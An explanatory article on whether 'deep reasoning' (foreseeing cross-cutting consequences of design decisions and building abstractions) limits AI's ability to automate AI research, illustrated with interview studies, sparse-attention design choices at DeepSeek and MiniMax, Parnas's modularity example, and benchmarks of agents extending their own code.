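# Deep reasoning as a bottleneck for AI that does AI research

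## What researchers mean by deep reasoning

In discussions of whether AI can automate AI research, deep reasoning is the ability to foresee how a design decision will affect the other parts of a system, and to form abstractions and reason with them. An abstraction is a simplified description that keeps only what matters for some purpose, such as a programming interface or a mathematical definition. This use of the term comes from interviews with AI researchers that David Owen of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, published in August 2024. Deep reasoning was one of five obstacles to automation that Owen drew from their answers.

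Automating AI research attracts attention because an AI system that could do the research could help build a better system, which might do it better still. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. How fast this loop could run depends on the work that humans still do. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of an expert workshop at Georgetown University, applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that says speeding up some parts of a process helps less and less once the remaining parts limit the overall speed. Deep reasoning is a candidate for the part that limits the speed of AI research.

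A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce text, including computer code. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It takes an action towards a goal with a tool, such as a web browser or a code runner, reads the result, and acts again. A scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this technique has led to particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A checkable reward is a training signal from an automatic test, such as a correct final answer or a passing test suite. Much research is open-ended, meaning that it has no fixed method and no automatic test of success, so it offers no checkable reward.

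### The 2024 interviews

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each, asking prepared open questions and following up on the answers. Three worked, or had recently worked, in large industrial AI labs and two in open-source projects; two were graduate students, and one had joined a start-up after a doctorate. Half of the eight had helped develop leading language models. Owen first asked about their daily work and what AI might take over within five years. Owen then showed them two test tasks for agents, one on changing a model's attention mechanism (the part that lets each word draw on earlier words) and one on fixing a bug, and asked what it would mean if an agent could do them.

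Owen then used thematic analysis, which involves reading the answers for recurring themes, marking which participants mentioned each one, and rereading the material as the themes become clearer. The resulting counts cover only participants who happened to bring up a theme. The participants had no list of obstacles to tick, so one who never mentioned deep reasoning may still have thought it a serious problem.

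Most of the obstacles seemed self-explanatory to Owen, "with the arguable exception of deep reasoning". Owen writes that the participants' examples involved "anticipating the implications of design or implementation decisions across interconnected areas", "creating and reasoning over abstractions", and "other necessary reasoning to enable research success". The last phrase could cover almost anything, so deep reasoning here means the first two.

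Owen's table of obstacles illustrates deep reasoning with one quotation, from a participant labelled P1. P1 was talking about code in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run. The problem was to find an abstraction that covers most of what a deep-learning programmer wants to do and also meets the hardware's requirements. P1 thought AI was "pretty far away" from this, and said that in GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, "the reasoning seems a little bit too shallow". The example fits both parts of Owen's explanation, because whoever designs the abstraction has to anticipate the programs people will write with it and how the chip will run them. But P1 also blamed "context ingestion", and Owen counts the handling of long inputs as a separate obstacle, so the example is not only about reasoning.

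Another of P1's remarks may explain why the reasoning seemed shallow. P1 wanted AI to "lift the simplest truth" out of messy data, and thought that training a model to predict the next word was a long way from producing that ability. P1 believed that an AI with that ability would also be able to do research, mathematics and first-rate software engineering.

The phrase also has uses that have little to do with Owen's obstacle. People often say "deep reasoning" when they mean a long chain of thought, the steps a reasoning model writes out. But a long chain is not necessarily deep, and Bengio and colleagues note that such chains can be irrelevant or repetitive. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) uses the phrase as the name of a method in which an agent builds a new scaffold for each task, splitting the task into small pieces and passing some of them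 to ordinary code. An agent using the method beat the strongest rival scaffold by 24.8% on average across four benchmarks. But those benchmarks test question answering and information seeking, and an agent could do well on them without having to foresee how a design decision affects other parts of a system.

### Five obstacles

The table gives an example of each obstacle from the interviews, with Owen's counts.

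| Obstacle | A participant's example | Participants who raised it | Of these, how many predicted substantial improvement within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | An agent reports that a new method failed, and the researcher cannot tell whether the method or the agent's code was at fault | 4 | 2 |
| Open-ended planning | A model scores 75% on a test, and the agent must find its own way to get it to 80% | 4 | 2 |
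| Long-context reasoning | A model accepts millions of words of input but may not be able to use them | 3 | 1 |
| Deep reasoning | Designing an abstraction for GPU code | 2 | 0 |
| Novelty | Finding training methods that work only at very large scale and never worked on small models | 2 | 0 |

Two of the eight raised deep reasoning, and neither predicted that it would improve substantially by 2029. These numbers are too small to show that researchers considered deep reasoning and novelty the most persistent obstacles. Reliability, planning and long context drew eleven mentions in total, five of which came with a prediction of substantial improvement. At that rate, two mentions of any obstacle would both lack such a prediction about three times in ten by chance. P1 was also one of the two participants who were pessimistic about automation generally, so the zero in the table may partly reflect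 P1's outlook.

Suppose a team wants its model to use less memory, and someone proposes storing the model's numbers with fewer digits. The edit may take only a few lines, but rounding errors may now build up during training, the evaluation software may fail to load saved copies of the model, and this month's scores may no longer be comparable with last month's. Each of these is a cross-cutting consequence, an effect on a part of the system that the team didn't change. Foreseeing these consequences before making the edit is deep reasoning.

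An agent that gets the edit right only nine times in ten has a reliability problem. If it has the evaluation code in its input but doesn't use it, it has a problem with long context. If the team had asked only for a one-third cut in memory use, without saying how to achieve it, the agent would have needed open-ended planning. If nobody had used the number format before, the agent would have had no past examples to draw on, which is what Owen's participants meant by novelty.

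In practice, the obstacles overlap. Open-ended planning requires deep reasoning whenever the steps affect one another, because a good plan depends on understanding what each step will do. Working with long context can require it too. Participant P2 called the ability to take in a long input "orthogonal" to the ability to use it, and using a whole code base well partly means seeing how its pieces depend on each other. Novelty is easier to separate from deep reasoning. P5 pointed out that much of the job, such as dealing with faults in large computing clusters, never gets into research papers. A model may fail at such work simply because it has read nothing about it, even if the reasoning is easy. Conversely, a familiar system with many connected parts can require a great deal of deep reasoning.

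### Research taste

Research taste is skill at judging which problems, ideas and results are worth pursuing. It is not among Owen's five obstacles, though it has since become the more popular subject. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) counts a researcher's choice of reading as part of taste, along with the choice of problems and methods. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) says taste matters most when a researcher must choose a direction before any verifiable objective exists. In the invented case above, the team would use taste to judge whether saving memory was worth its week.

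Predictions are easier to check than judgments of taste. If someone predicts that saved copies will fail to load, the team can find out the same afternoon whether that is right. Competent people often disagree about a judgment of taste, and the dispute may last for years. When Trehan and Chopra showed ten people a project's results and two possible next steps, 61% of the choices went to the step that the project's authors had recommended. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE*, asked AI safety researchers to rate research proposals. Before any discussion or filtering, one researcher's preference matched a colleague's 53% of the time, barely above chance. On the 92 pairs of proposals left after filtering for clear preferences, they estimate that experienced researchers are 77% accurate. The best model they tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 60%.

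Some of what researchers measure as taste may be deep reasoning. Zhong and colleagues gave six models the literature of four fields up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with the papers that people in those fields published in 2026. The proposals reached only about 18% of the human level in matching the papers' ideas. They matched the papers' problems and motivations far more often than their concrete approaches and research plans. Deep reasoning is likely to matter in getting from a worthwhile problem to an approach that would work, although the benchmark was not built to test this. Several of the models were light, cheap ones such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the figures probably understate what the best systems can do.

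Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed a year after Owen, 15 distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Some called the missing ability creativity, and others called it taste. Two said that a model can produce many ideas and that the hard part is validation, or telling the good ones from the bad. The distinction between having ideas and carrying them out is useful, but it doesn't give deep reasoning a separate category. Most people would class P1's GPU problem as carrying out an idea, yet it was P1's example of what AI could not do.

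### The research cycle

One participant, P1, told Owen that "research goes in cycles", and Owen divides the cycle into four stages. Creating hypotheses covers choosing a direction and planning in detail how to turn it into experiments. Owen treats designing experiments as mostly engineering: writing a first working version, speeding up an existing system, and finding and fixing bugs. Running experiments means allocating computers and monitoring training runs. In the analysis stage, the researcher decides whether the results support the hypothesis and works out why the system behaved as it did. The participants also spent time communicating and reading other people's work.

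The stages do not follow a strict order. A bug or an odd result in the middle of an experiment starts a smaller cycle of hypotheses and tests, and the findings can change the larger question.

Owen breaks the four stages into eight kinds of task and rates two of them, high-level planning and the analysis of results, as harder to automate. He cites deep reasoning as part of the reason for both. Planning requires it because early decisions shape everything after them. In analysis, the researcher has to trace a disappointing score back through the connected parts to its cause, which may be the idea, the code, the data or the way the team measured the result. Owen rates first versions, debugging and the monitoring of runs as easier, and all eight participants agreed that AI would take over implementation before hypotheses or analysis. But P1's example is closest to performance engineering, which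 Owen rates as uncertain, so an engineering task can also require deep reasoning.

Toner and colleagues propose a ladder of four rungs for tracking automation: software and hardware engineering, conducting experiments, ideation, and strategy and leadership. They add that the rungs overlap, since designing the structure of a new software system may take more sophistication than carrying out a simple experiment. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the research cycle into over sixty tasks and rates how far current AI automates each one, from 0 to 5. Because the ratings are for tasks, a low rating does not by itself show which ability AI lacks.

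According to Owen's participants, the stages that most need deep reasoning take up relatively little dedicated time, while engineering takes up a great deal. This affects how much of a bottleneck deep reasoning can be. If automation eliminates a share *p* of a project's hours and leaves the rest unchanged, the project runs 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. If deep reasoning takes up only a tenth of the hours, automating everything else makes the project ten times as fast, even if humans still do all the deep reasoning.

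There are two objections to this view. First, P3 stressed that early decisions strongly affect the work that follows, and a laboratory that runs experiments ten times as fast can also run the wrong ones faster. Second, two participants doubted that the stages separate so cleanly. A researcher who has not worked through the implementation may not understand it well enough to interpret the results or think of the next hypothesis. In that case, the tenth of the work left to humans would grow as machines took over the rest.

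### Limits of the study

Eight people are a small sample, and Owen found them through their publications, existing contacts and referrals. Most stressed that they had low confidence in their forecasts. Owen calls the examples attached to each obstacle "illustrative", and the explanation of deep reasoning is loose enough that two readers might classify the same task differently. The study is good evidence that working researchers recognised a difficulty of this kind, but not of how common that view was or how large the difficulty is.

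Its age matters more, because P1 was judging GPT-4, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, only the month after Owen's report appeared. By July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to Bengio and colleagues. P1 had thought next-word prediction was far from unlocking abilities such as mathematics, and developers achieved these results by adding new kinds of training to it. Tests on current models are needed to show whether that added training has deepened the reasoning P1 found shallow.

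## Replacing a model's attention mechanism: coding, debugging and deciding compared

One of the two tasks that Owen showed the interviewees was to replace a model's attention mechanism with sparse attention, which uses less compute. Engineers at several AI companies have since had to consider making the same change. It involves writing the code, debugging the first version, and deciding whether the company's next model should use sparse attention. That decision depends much more on deep reasoning than the coding does.

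### Full and sparse attention

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer of the model, the attention mechanism computes three vectors (lists of numbers) for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process token *t*, it compares that token's query with the key of every token up to *t*, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1. The output is the weighted average of the values:

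*o*(*t*) = Σ *α*(*t*, *i*) *v*(*i*), with *α*(*t*, *i*) proportional to exp(*q*(*t*) · *k*(*i*) / √*d*)

Here the sum runs over all tokens *i* up to *t*, and *d* is the length of the vectors. This is full attention, and a layer does it several times in parallel, in units called heads. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. When the model generates text, the software also keeps all earlier keys and values in a KV cache in the GPU's memory, so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

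Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens. The simplest kind is a sliding window, which covers the most recent stretch of text and ignores everything before it. A more flexible kind adds a small component, the indexer, that gives every earlier token a rough score and passes only the best ones to the main attention. In the design that the Chinese company DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the score of an earlier token *s* is

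*I*(*t*, *s*) = Σ *w*(*t*, *j*) · ReLU(*q*(*t*, *j*) · *k*(*s*))

The sum runs over the indexer's few heads *j*, each with its own query and weight, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The main attention then runs on the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. *IndexCache* (2026) gives this number and proposes a way to reduce the indexer's computation.

### Coding the change

In Owen's version of the task, an agent receives a codebase and a trained model, swaps in sparse attention, trains the model a little further and measures the result. Someone else has already chosen the design and the measurements. *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a contest with a narrower task, which splits DeepSeek's design into two kernels, small programs that each run one operation on a GPU. The first takes queries and keys and returns a list of selected positions,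 and the second computes attention over that list. Entrants don't have to decide whether selecting 2,048 tokens is enough, and an automatic test can compare each kernel's output with that of a slow but simple version.

Five of the eight interviewees thought an agent able to do tasks like Owen's would speed up AI research significantly. P4 had spent most of a month implementing variants of sparse attention from the literature, and estimated that such an agent could take over 60% of the work. P8 expected it to save "hours or days in a multi-month project", because this piece of code was "not that complicated". Both may be right about their own jobs, since P4's project included comparing kinds of attention.

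Participants also noted that an agent might pass the task and still manage only changes that are easy to isolate, so Owen's list of improvements includes a companion task with wider effects, such as a new way of dividing training among GPUs. P7 pointed out that "well-defined" can mean either that the agent has seen similar examples in its training data or that it has the documentation a human researcher would get. P7 thought competence at the first kind of task less useful, because new research seldom has examples to copy.

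### Debugging it

Owen's second task was to fix a concurrency error in CUDA streams, which are queues of GPU operations that can run at the same time. Such an error occurs when an operation in one queue starts before another queue has finished writing the data it needs. Six of the eight thought an agent that could debug would be a real help. P3 estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the first failure.

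Some objected that this example was too easy because it came with a clear error that an agent could reproduce. P8 described a harder case, in which the code reports no error but the results are mathematically wrong. P8 thought an agent that could debug that would be "infinitely more useful".

Sparse attention can produce both kinds of failure, sometimes from a single mistake. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such mistake at the Chinese company MiniMax. Its engineers trained the indexer with an extra signal that pushed the indexer's scores towards the main attention's weights, but at first this signal also reached the rest of the model. With a strong signal, training obviously broke down within a few hundred steps. With a weaker one, training looked normal, but the model's scores on ordinary short tests gradually slipped. Lai and colleagues think the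 rest of the model was changing to suit the indexer, because a simpler main attention is easier to match. The engineers blocked the signal from leaving the indexer, and both problems went away.

Hard debugging therefore needs some deep reasoning too, since the engineer has to work out how a training signal in one part of the system could lower test scores elsewhere. But the fault has already happened, so the engineer can switch off a suspected cause and see whether the symptom disappears. Someone choosing a design has to anticipate faults in a system that nobody has built yet.

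### What the change would save

The decision can start with arithmetic. Take a model with 64 layers, each with 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, that stores each number in 16 bits, or 2 bytes. For a text of 131,072 tokens, the keys and values take up

2 × 64 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 131,072 bytes = 34,359,738,368 bytes = 32 GiB

The first 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. To generate one more token, full attention reads all 32 GiB. Attention over only 2,048 tokens would read a sixty-fourth of that, or 0.5 GiB. This could speed up generation, which is often limited more by reading memory than by arithmetic. However, all 32 GiB must stay available because the indexer may select any earlier token at a later step. The same memory therefore holds no more users' texts than before.

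The sum also leaves out the data needed to select tokens. The indexer needs its own key for every token and reads all of these keys at every step. If it keeps one key of dimension 128 per token in each layer, also in 16 bits, that adds 64 × 128 × 2 × 131,072 bytes, or 2 GiB.

| Design | Stored for the text | Read for each new token |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 32 GiB | 32 GiB |
| Sparse attention, ignoring selection | 32 GiB | 0.5 GiB |
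| Sparse attention with the indexer's keys | 34 GiB | 2.5 GiB |

The reads now fall by a factor of about 13 instead of 64, and most of the remaining reads are used to choose which tokens to attend to. This estimate still leaves out the model's weights, the texts of other users on the same GPU, and the fact that GPUs read scattered memory less efficiently than adjacent memory. MiniMax's design selects 16 blocks of 128 adjacent tokens partly for that last reason.

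To select tokens, the indexer still scores every earlier one, so its work grows with the square of the text's length. According to *IndexCache*, it takes up a significant part of the attention computation in long texts. The formulas given by Lai and colleagues imply that, in their test model, the main attention needs 256 times less computation when it uses only 2,048 tokens, averaged over a text of about a million tokens. Adding the indexer, with index keys of dimension 128, reduces the saving to 28.4 times, the figure they report, and selection then accounts for eight-ninths of the remaining computation.

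The measured gains were smaller still. On Nvidia's H800 GPUs, the model processed a million-token prompt 14.2 times as fast as with full attention, and generated text 7.6 times as fast. Lai and colleagues attribute the difference to the work of building the index, gathering scattered data and balancing the load across the chip. Anyone who expected a 256-fold speed-up on prompts would have overestimated it by a factor of 18.

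### Consequences at DeepSeek

DeepSeek built V3.2 from an existing model, V3.1-Terminus, by adding sparse attention as the only change to the architecture and continuing training. The engineers first trained the indexer to imitate the full attention, with everything else frozen. They then switched on selection and trained the whole model. This is a careful way to make a risky change, because the model starts from known behaviour and there are few possible causes if it gets worse.

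Its successor changed much more. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the new attention merges the keys and values of several neighbouring tokens into one compressed entry. Some layers then select among these entries, while others compress far more heavily and use every resulting entry. Compression shrinks the KV cache, which selection alone leaves at full size. DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens the cache is about 2% of the size a common design needs. That design has eight 128-dimensional heads, as in the calculation above, so with 64 layers the cache would take about 5 GiB instead of 256.

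The compression had consequences well outside the attention code. A token must not use a compressed entry that contains later tokens, because the model would then see the text it is supposed to predict. This also cuts the token off from earlier tokens in its own block, which are often the most relevant ones, so DeepSeek added a sliding window of recent, uncompressed tokens. But the window and the compressed entries follow different rules for discarding old tokens, which violated the assumptions of PagedAttention, a widely used method of managing the KV cache when a model serves users. The engineers had to design a new cache layout and a matching kernel.

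The training code also had to change. DeepSeek splits long texts across GPUs, and a group of tokens due for compression could now straddle two of them, so each GPU has to pass its last few entries to the next. The usual code for training sparse attention also adds up numbers in an order that varies from run to run, so rounding makes each run slightly different and sudden jumps in training harder to trace. To prevent this, DeepSeek gave each processor on the chip its own buffer and fixed the order of the final sum. The new design also let the engineers normalise queries and keys directly, which made one safeguard against unstable training unnecessary.

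These are cross-cutting consequences, as defined earlier, and an engineer who knew the whole system could have worked out most of them on paper. It is much harder to work out how a new attention mechanism will affect the model's quality.

### MiniMax's return to full attention

MiniMax learned this with an earlier model, Text-01, which combined full attention with linear attention. Linear attention has the same purpose as sparse attention, but it works by condensing all the earlier text into a summary of fixed size. *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, by Sun, the head of pretraining for the company's later M2 model, reports that the hybrid looked as good as full attention on the standard tests of the time, as did MiniMax's small hybrids. At a larger scale, the hybrid had clear deficits in complex multi-hop reasoning, where the model has to connect several facts from different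 places. MiniMax also ran into serious trouble with numerical precision when it trained the next model, M1, by reinforcement learning (training on rewards).

M2 went back to full attention in every layer, and MiniMax (2025) explained why on 30 October. Besides quality, Sun named three practical obstacles to linear attention. It was more sensitive to low-precision storage, and it had to work with both prefix caching, which reuses computation when conversations begin with the same text, and speculative decoding, in which the model checks several quickly drafted tokens at once. Sun thought all three were solvable.

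MiniMax had also tried sliding windows for M2. Its engineers put windows in some layers or heads of a full-attention model, then continued training it on hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports the scores. The last two rows below come from a later training stage than the others.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
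| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translating from a rare language with reference material in the prompt (MTOB) | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| Agent in retail customer service (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| Agent in telecom customer service (τ²-Bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |

A team that had stopped after the first three rows would have adopted the windows. Sun's explanation is that some heads learn early in pretraining to fetch information from far back in a text, and later training can hardly change them. Those heads could keep full attention, but Sun thought it nearly impossible to find them all. If that explanation is right, the experiment is evidence against converting a finished model, but much weaker evidence against building one with windows from the start.

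It is also weak evidence against what DeepSeek did. Neither of the designs MiniMax rejected had a learned indexer, so the two companies' 2025 decisions do not contradict each other. A theorem in *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) does suggest that multi-hop reasoning is a natural weak point of both linear hybrids and selection. The theorem is about function composition, where the result of one lookup determines the next. It shows that a block combining recurrent layers, such as linear attention, with one attention layer needs memory that grows at least as fast as the square root of the input length. The bound also holds when the attention layer can use only a few selected tokens. But a real model stacks many blocks, so the theorem does not show that such a model must fail. The theorem also appeared about a year after MiniMax had decided.

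### What newer models use

By June 2026 MiniMax had changed its mind again. Its M3 model uses sparse attention with a learned indexer in 57 of its 60 layers, and Sun co-wrote the paper on the method. This time the engineers tested variants on a model with 10 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), then trained matched models of 109 billion parameters, with full and with sparse attention, on 3 trillion tokens each. The curves of training loss, which measures errors in predicting the next token, were almost identical.

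Lai and colleagues also converted a full-attention model and trained it further on long texts. At 128,000 tokens, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER, a set of long-text tests, compared with 72.0 for the original. Its score on the part that requires following a chain of variables fell only from 97.8 to 96.8. On a different set of tests, it lost 2.1 points in finding and ranking documents, and Lai and colleagues leave the remaining gap in long-text retrieval to future work.

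Other companies have not settled on one design. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers 58 releases whose attention design is public. None of the six from 2022 and 2023 mixed different kinds of attention or memory, but nine of the 25 from 2024 and 2025 did, as did 17 of the 27 from 2026 up to 22 September. The paper also lists the attention used by eleven of the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download. Six select tokens or blocks by content, as DeepSeek's and MiniMax's do. Three combine full attention with layers that keep a running summary. MiMo-V2.6-Pro uses sliding windows in 60 of its 70 layers, the general approach that failed for M2. K2-Horizon still uses full attention throughout. All eleven keep some way of retrieving individual earlier tokens or blocks. Tan and colleagues warn that the list does not show which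 attention is best, because the models differ in size, training and much else.

### Why deciding is harder

One could reply that a laboratory doesn't need foresight if it can test a design on small models and use a scaling law, a formula fitted to small training runs, to predict how a large model will turn out. MiniMax's history partly supports this. Its engineers reached a usable sparse design mostly by experiment, and they had not foreseen the faults in their earlier hybrid. An agent that could run the same experiments would not need better foresight than they had.

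How well the reply holds up depends on what makes the decision hard. Feedback on a design often comes late, but some comes early. The strong version of MiniMax's training fault appeared within a few hundred steps. In another pilot, a fixed window with the same token budget as the learned indexer did worse throughout training, so the difference was clear well before the end. MiniMax found the multi-hop deficits late because its early tests did not measure them. Once it knew of the weakness, it built a substitute test that took less compute, though Sun was unsure whether it would predict performance at a still larger scale. Researchers can use small experiments to answer only the questions they have thought to ask, and thinking of the right ones takes deep reasoning.

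The computation required limits feedback more severely. Timing a kernel takes little computation, and calculating memory use takes almost none. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and MiniMax's test models used 6 billion of their parameters for each token. By that rule, the two full-length runs together took about an eighth of the computation of M2's pretraining. Harder tests also give noisier results for the same amount of computation. In the sliding-window experiment, the scores on GAIA-103, a set of 103 questions for agents, were 53.4 and 51.5, a difference of two questions. Sun complains that the computation needed for a clear signal grows enormously as tasks get harder, which is a problem when the change is meant to save computation.

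If two models share their data, size and training method, any large difference between them is probably due to the attention mechanism. But that finding may not hold for other data or training methods. According to Sun, a result from last month's mixture of training data could be reversed on today's. A laboratory can rerun the comparison, but not every month at full size.

Scaling laws help most with effects that change smoothly with size. They usually describe training loss, which can miss differences that matter to users. The converted 109-billion-parameter model scored 57.9 on a standard coding test, against 61.0 for full attention, although the two were almost equal at predicting the text of software tasks. The sparse-attention task depends on small experiments remaining useful for future research, which is the only weakness Owen lists for that task without suggesting a remedy. M3 has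 428 billion parameters, about four times as many as the largest models in the published comparison, so the decision to build it still involved extrapolating from smaller models.

Components can also interact. A system with *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that might affect each other, which is 45 for ten components, and an eleventh adds ten more. For example, in MiniMax's 10-billion-parameter pilot, the model did best when the indexer also added an output of its own to the layer. The engineers later introduced a warm-up period in which the model used full attention while the indexer learned, and in the full-scale setting the extra output turned out to be unnecessary. The pilot's finding had depended on a component that later changed. Testing every combination of ten optional features would take 1,024 training runs. Most pairs hardly interact in practice, so an engineer who can guess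 the three or four that matter can avoid most of those runs. A test of the whole system can reveal a bad combination that nobody predicted, but it comes after the team has built everything and doesn't show which pair caused the problem.

Finally, much of what a designer needs to know is never written down, particularly about designs that failed. The public learned of MiniMax's sliding-window experiment because the company had accidentally left the code in M2's release and people asked why the model did not use it. Sun answered with a short summary, and the detailed scores followed in May 2026. Experiments can recover such knowledge, but only by repeating the failure. An agent inside a company might read the records of old experiments, if the engineers kept any. Those records may improve when agents write the code, since their logs can preserve every decision, including those behind abandoned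 designs.

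## Software that must be extended many times

MiniMax found the flaws in its hybrid design only after building it, and the same often happens with ordinary software. A badly designed program can pass its whole test suite, because the tests check only what the program does today. The flaws show up when the requirements change, because the design determines how many parts of the program someone has to rewrite.

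### Two designs for one program

The classic example is David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), which compares two ways of dividing a small indexing program into modules, parts that different people can write separately. The program takes a list of lines, produces every rotation of each line by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the rotations in alphabetical order. From "the cat sat" it also makes "cat sat the" and "sat the cat", so a reader can look the line up under any of its words.

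Parnas thought most programmers would draw a flowchart and turn each step into a module: input, rotation, alphabetizing and output, with a control module to run them in order. The input module packs the characters into memory, four to a machine word, and keeps a table of where each line starts. Instead of copying text, the rotation module makes a list of pairs, each holding a line's number and the address where one of that line's rotations begins. The alphabetizing module sorts the pairs, and the output module uses them to find the characters. All of these modules therefore depend on how the input module laid out the memory.

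In Parnas's alternative, one module stores the text, and no other module may access the memory directly. To get the third character of the second word in line 5, another module calls the storage module's function CHAR(5, 2, 3). The rotation module provides a similar function for the rotated lines. Parnas called this principle information hiding, meaning that each module contains a design decision that the rest of the program does not depend on.

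Parnas considered five likely changes to the program. One is to store one character per word instead of four if packing proves too slow. This would require changing every module in the flowchart design, but only the inside of the storage module in the information-hiding design, because CHAR(5, 2, 3) would still return the same character.

| Change | Modules affected in the flowchart design | Modules affected in the information-hiding design |
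|---|---|---|
| New input format | Input | Input |
| Not all lines kept in main memory | All | Storage |
| Characters packed differently | All | Storage |
| Rotated lines stored in full | Rotation, alphabetizing, output | Rotation |
| Lines sorted only when needed | At least alphabetizing and output | Alphabetizing |

Both designs work, and Parnas pointed out that the finished machine code could be identical. In that case, no test that only runs the program could distinguish them.

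Information hiding takes both parts of deep reasoning, because the designer has to foresee which decisions may change and find an abstraction, here CHAR, that will still hold after they do. Parnas's rotation module fixed the order of the rotations, which he later called a design error because it needlessly ruled out a version that produces them already in alphabetical order. Hiding can also slow a program down, since the modules call one another constantly, so hiding every decision that might conceivably change is not a safe default.

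*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a benchmark by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The task was to write a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints warnings to the standard error stream, and to use it for every warning in a C++ project. When a warning was several lines long, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through LOG_WARNING and the rest directly to the error stream. The output is correct, but if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each of these warnings will go to the file.

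The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur went further than Parnas. In the 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' heads, an understanding of why each part is as it is and how the program could meet new demands. Naur described a group that took over a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) with full documentation and advice from its makers. The newcomers kept proposing patches that would have spoiled the structure, while the makers could see at once how the existing structure allowed for the change. If Naur was right, an agent that opens an unfamiliar program lacks an understanding that it can't get simply by reading the code. But an agent can reread the whole program far faster than a person can, and may be able to rebuild more of the theory than Naur's newcomers did.

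### Agents that extend their own code

Most coding benchmarks set an agent one task at a time, so a poor design does not make its later work harder. MIT's *Can AI really code?* (2025) reports that Alex Gu, Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues called for shared tests of, among other things, how well models restructure code and how long their bug fixes last. Gu later helped build *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), in which an agent's early design decisions affect its later work. The benchmark has 36 problems with three to eight stages each, 196 stages in all. At each stage, the agent receives a new specification and the program it wrote at the previous stage. The specification covers only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent must choose the internal structure, and the tests are hidden.

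In one problem, an agent must write a program that searches source code. At the first stage, the program has to handle only Python files. The second stage adds JavaScript and C++, the third adds patterns that match the structure of code, the fourth adds automatic fixes, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that builds Python into every part of the program will have a lot to rewrite. The first stage's specification lets each search rule carry a list of languages, even though Python is the only permitted entry, and a programmer who noticed this would probably guess that other languages were coming.

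None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested passed every test at every stage of any problem. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 29 of the 196 stages, or 14.8%. The scoring is strict because tests from earlier stages still apply, so an uncorrected mistake at the second stage causes every later stage to fail. GPT-5.5 succeeded at 28.1% of stages when only each stage's new tests counted, and at 66.8% when only the functions spelled out in the specification counted. The team had also excluded problems that leading agents could solve in one go, so the low scores were partly a result of how the problems were chosen.

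The decline within problems is more informative than the low scores. Across the models, the success rate on spelled-out functions fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, while the cost of a stage more than doubled. Some of this decline may be because later stages are harder. Orlanski and colleagues cite a similar decline in EvoClaw, another 2026 benchmark, which chains agents' code across 98 milestones. Pass rates there fell from 80% to 38%.

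They also measured the code itself. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that lies in its most complicated functions. To calculate it, Orlanski and colleagues give each function *f* a mass:

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √(lines in *f*)

CC is cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. Erosion is the fraction of the total mass in functions with a CC above 10. For example, a program might have one function of 100 lines with a CC of 20, and ten functions of 25 lines with a CC of 4 each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, so the erosion is 200/400, or 0.5.

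Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Averaged over all stages, the agents' code scored 0.68 for erosion and 0.44 for verbosity, compared with 0.34 and 0.19 in 473 open-source Python projects. Human code decays too, but less often and more slowly, with erosion rising in 53% of those projects. The growth in the agents' verbosity came almost entirely from duplication, which nearly doubled over the course of a problem.

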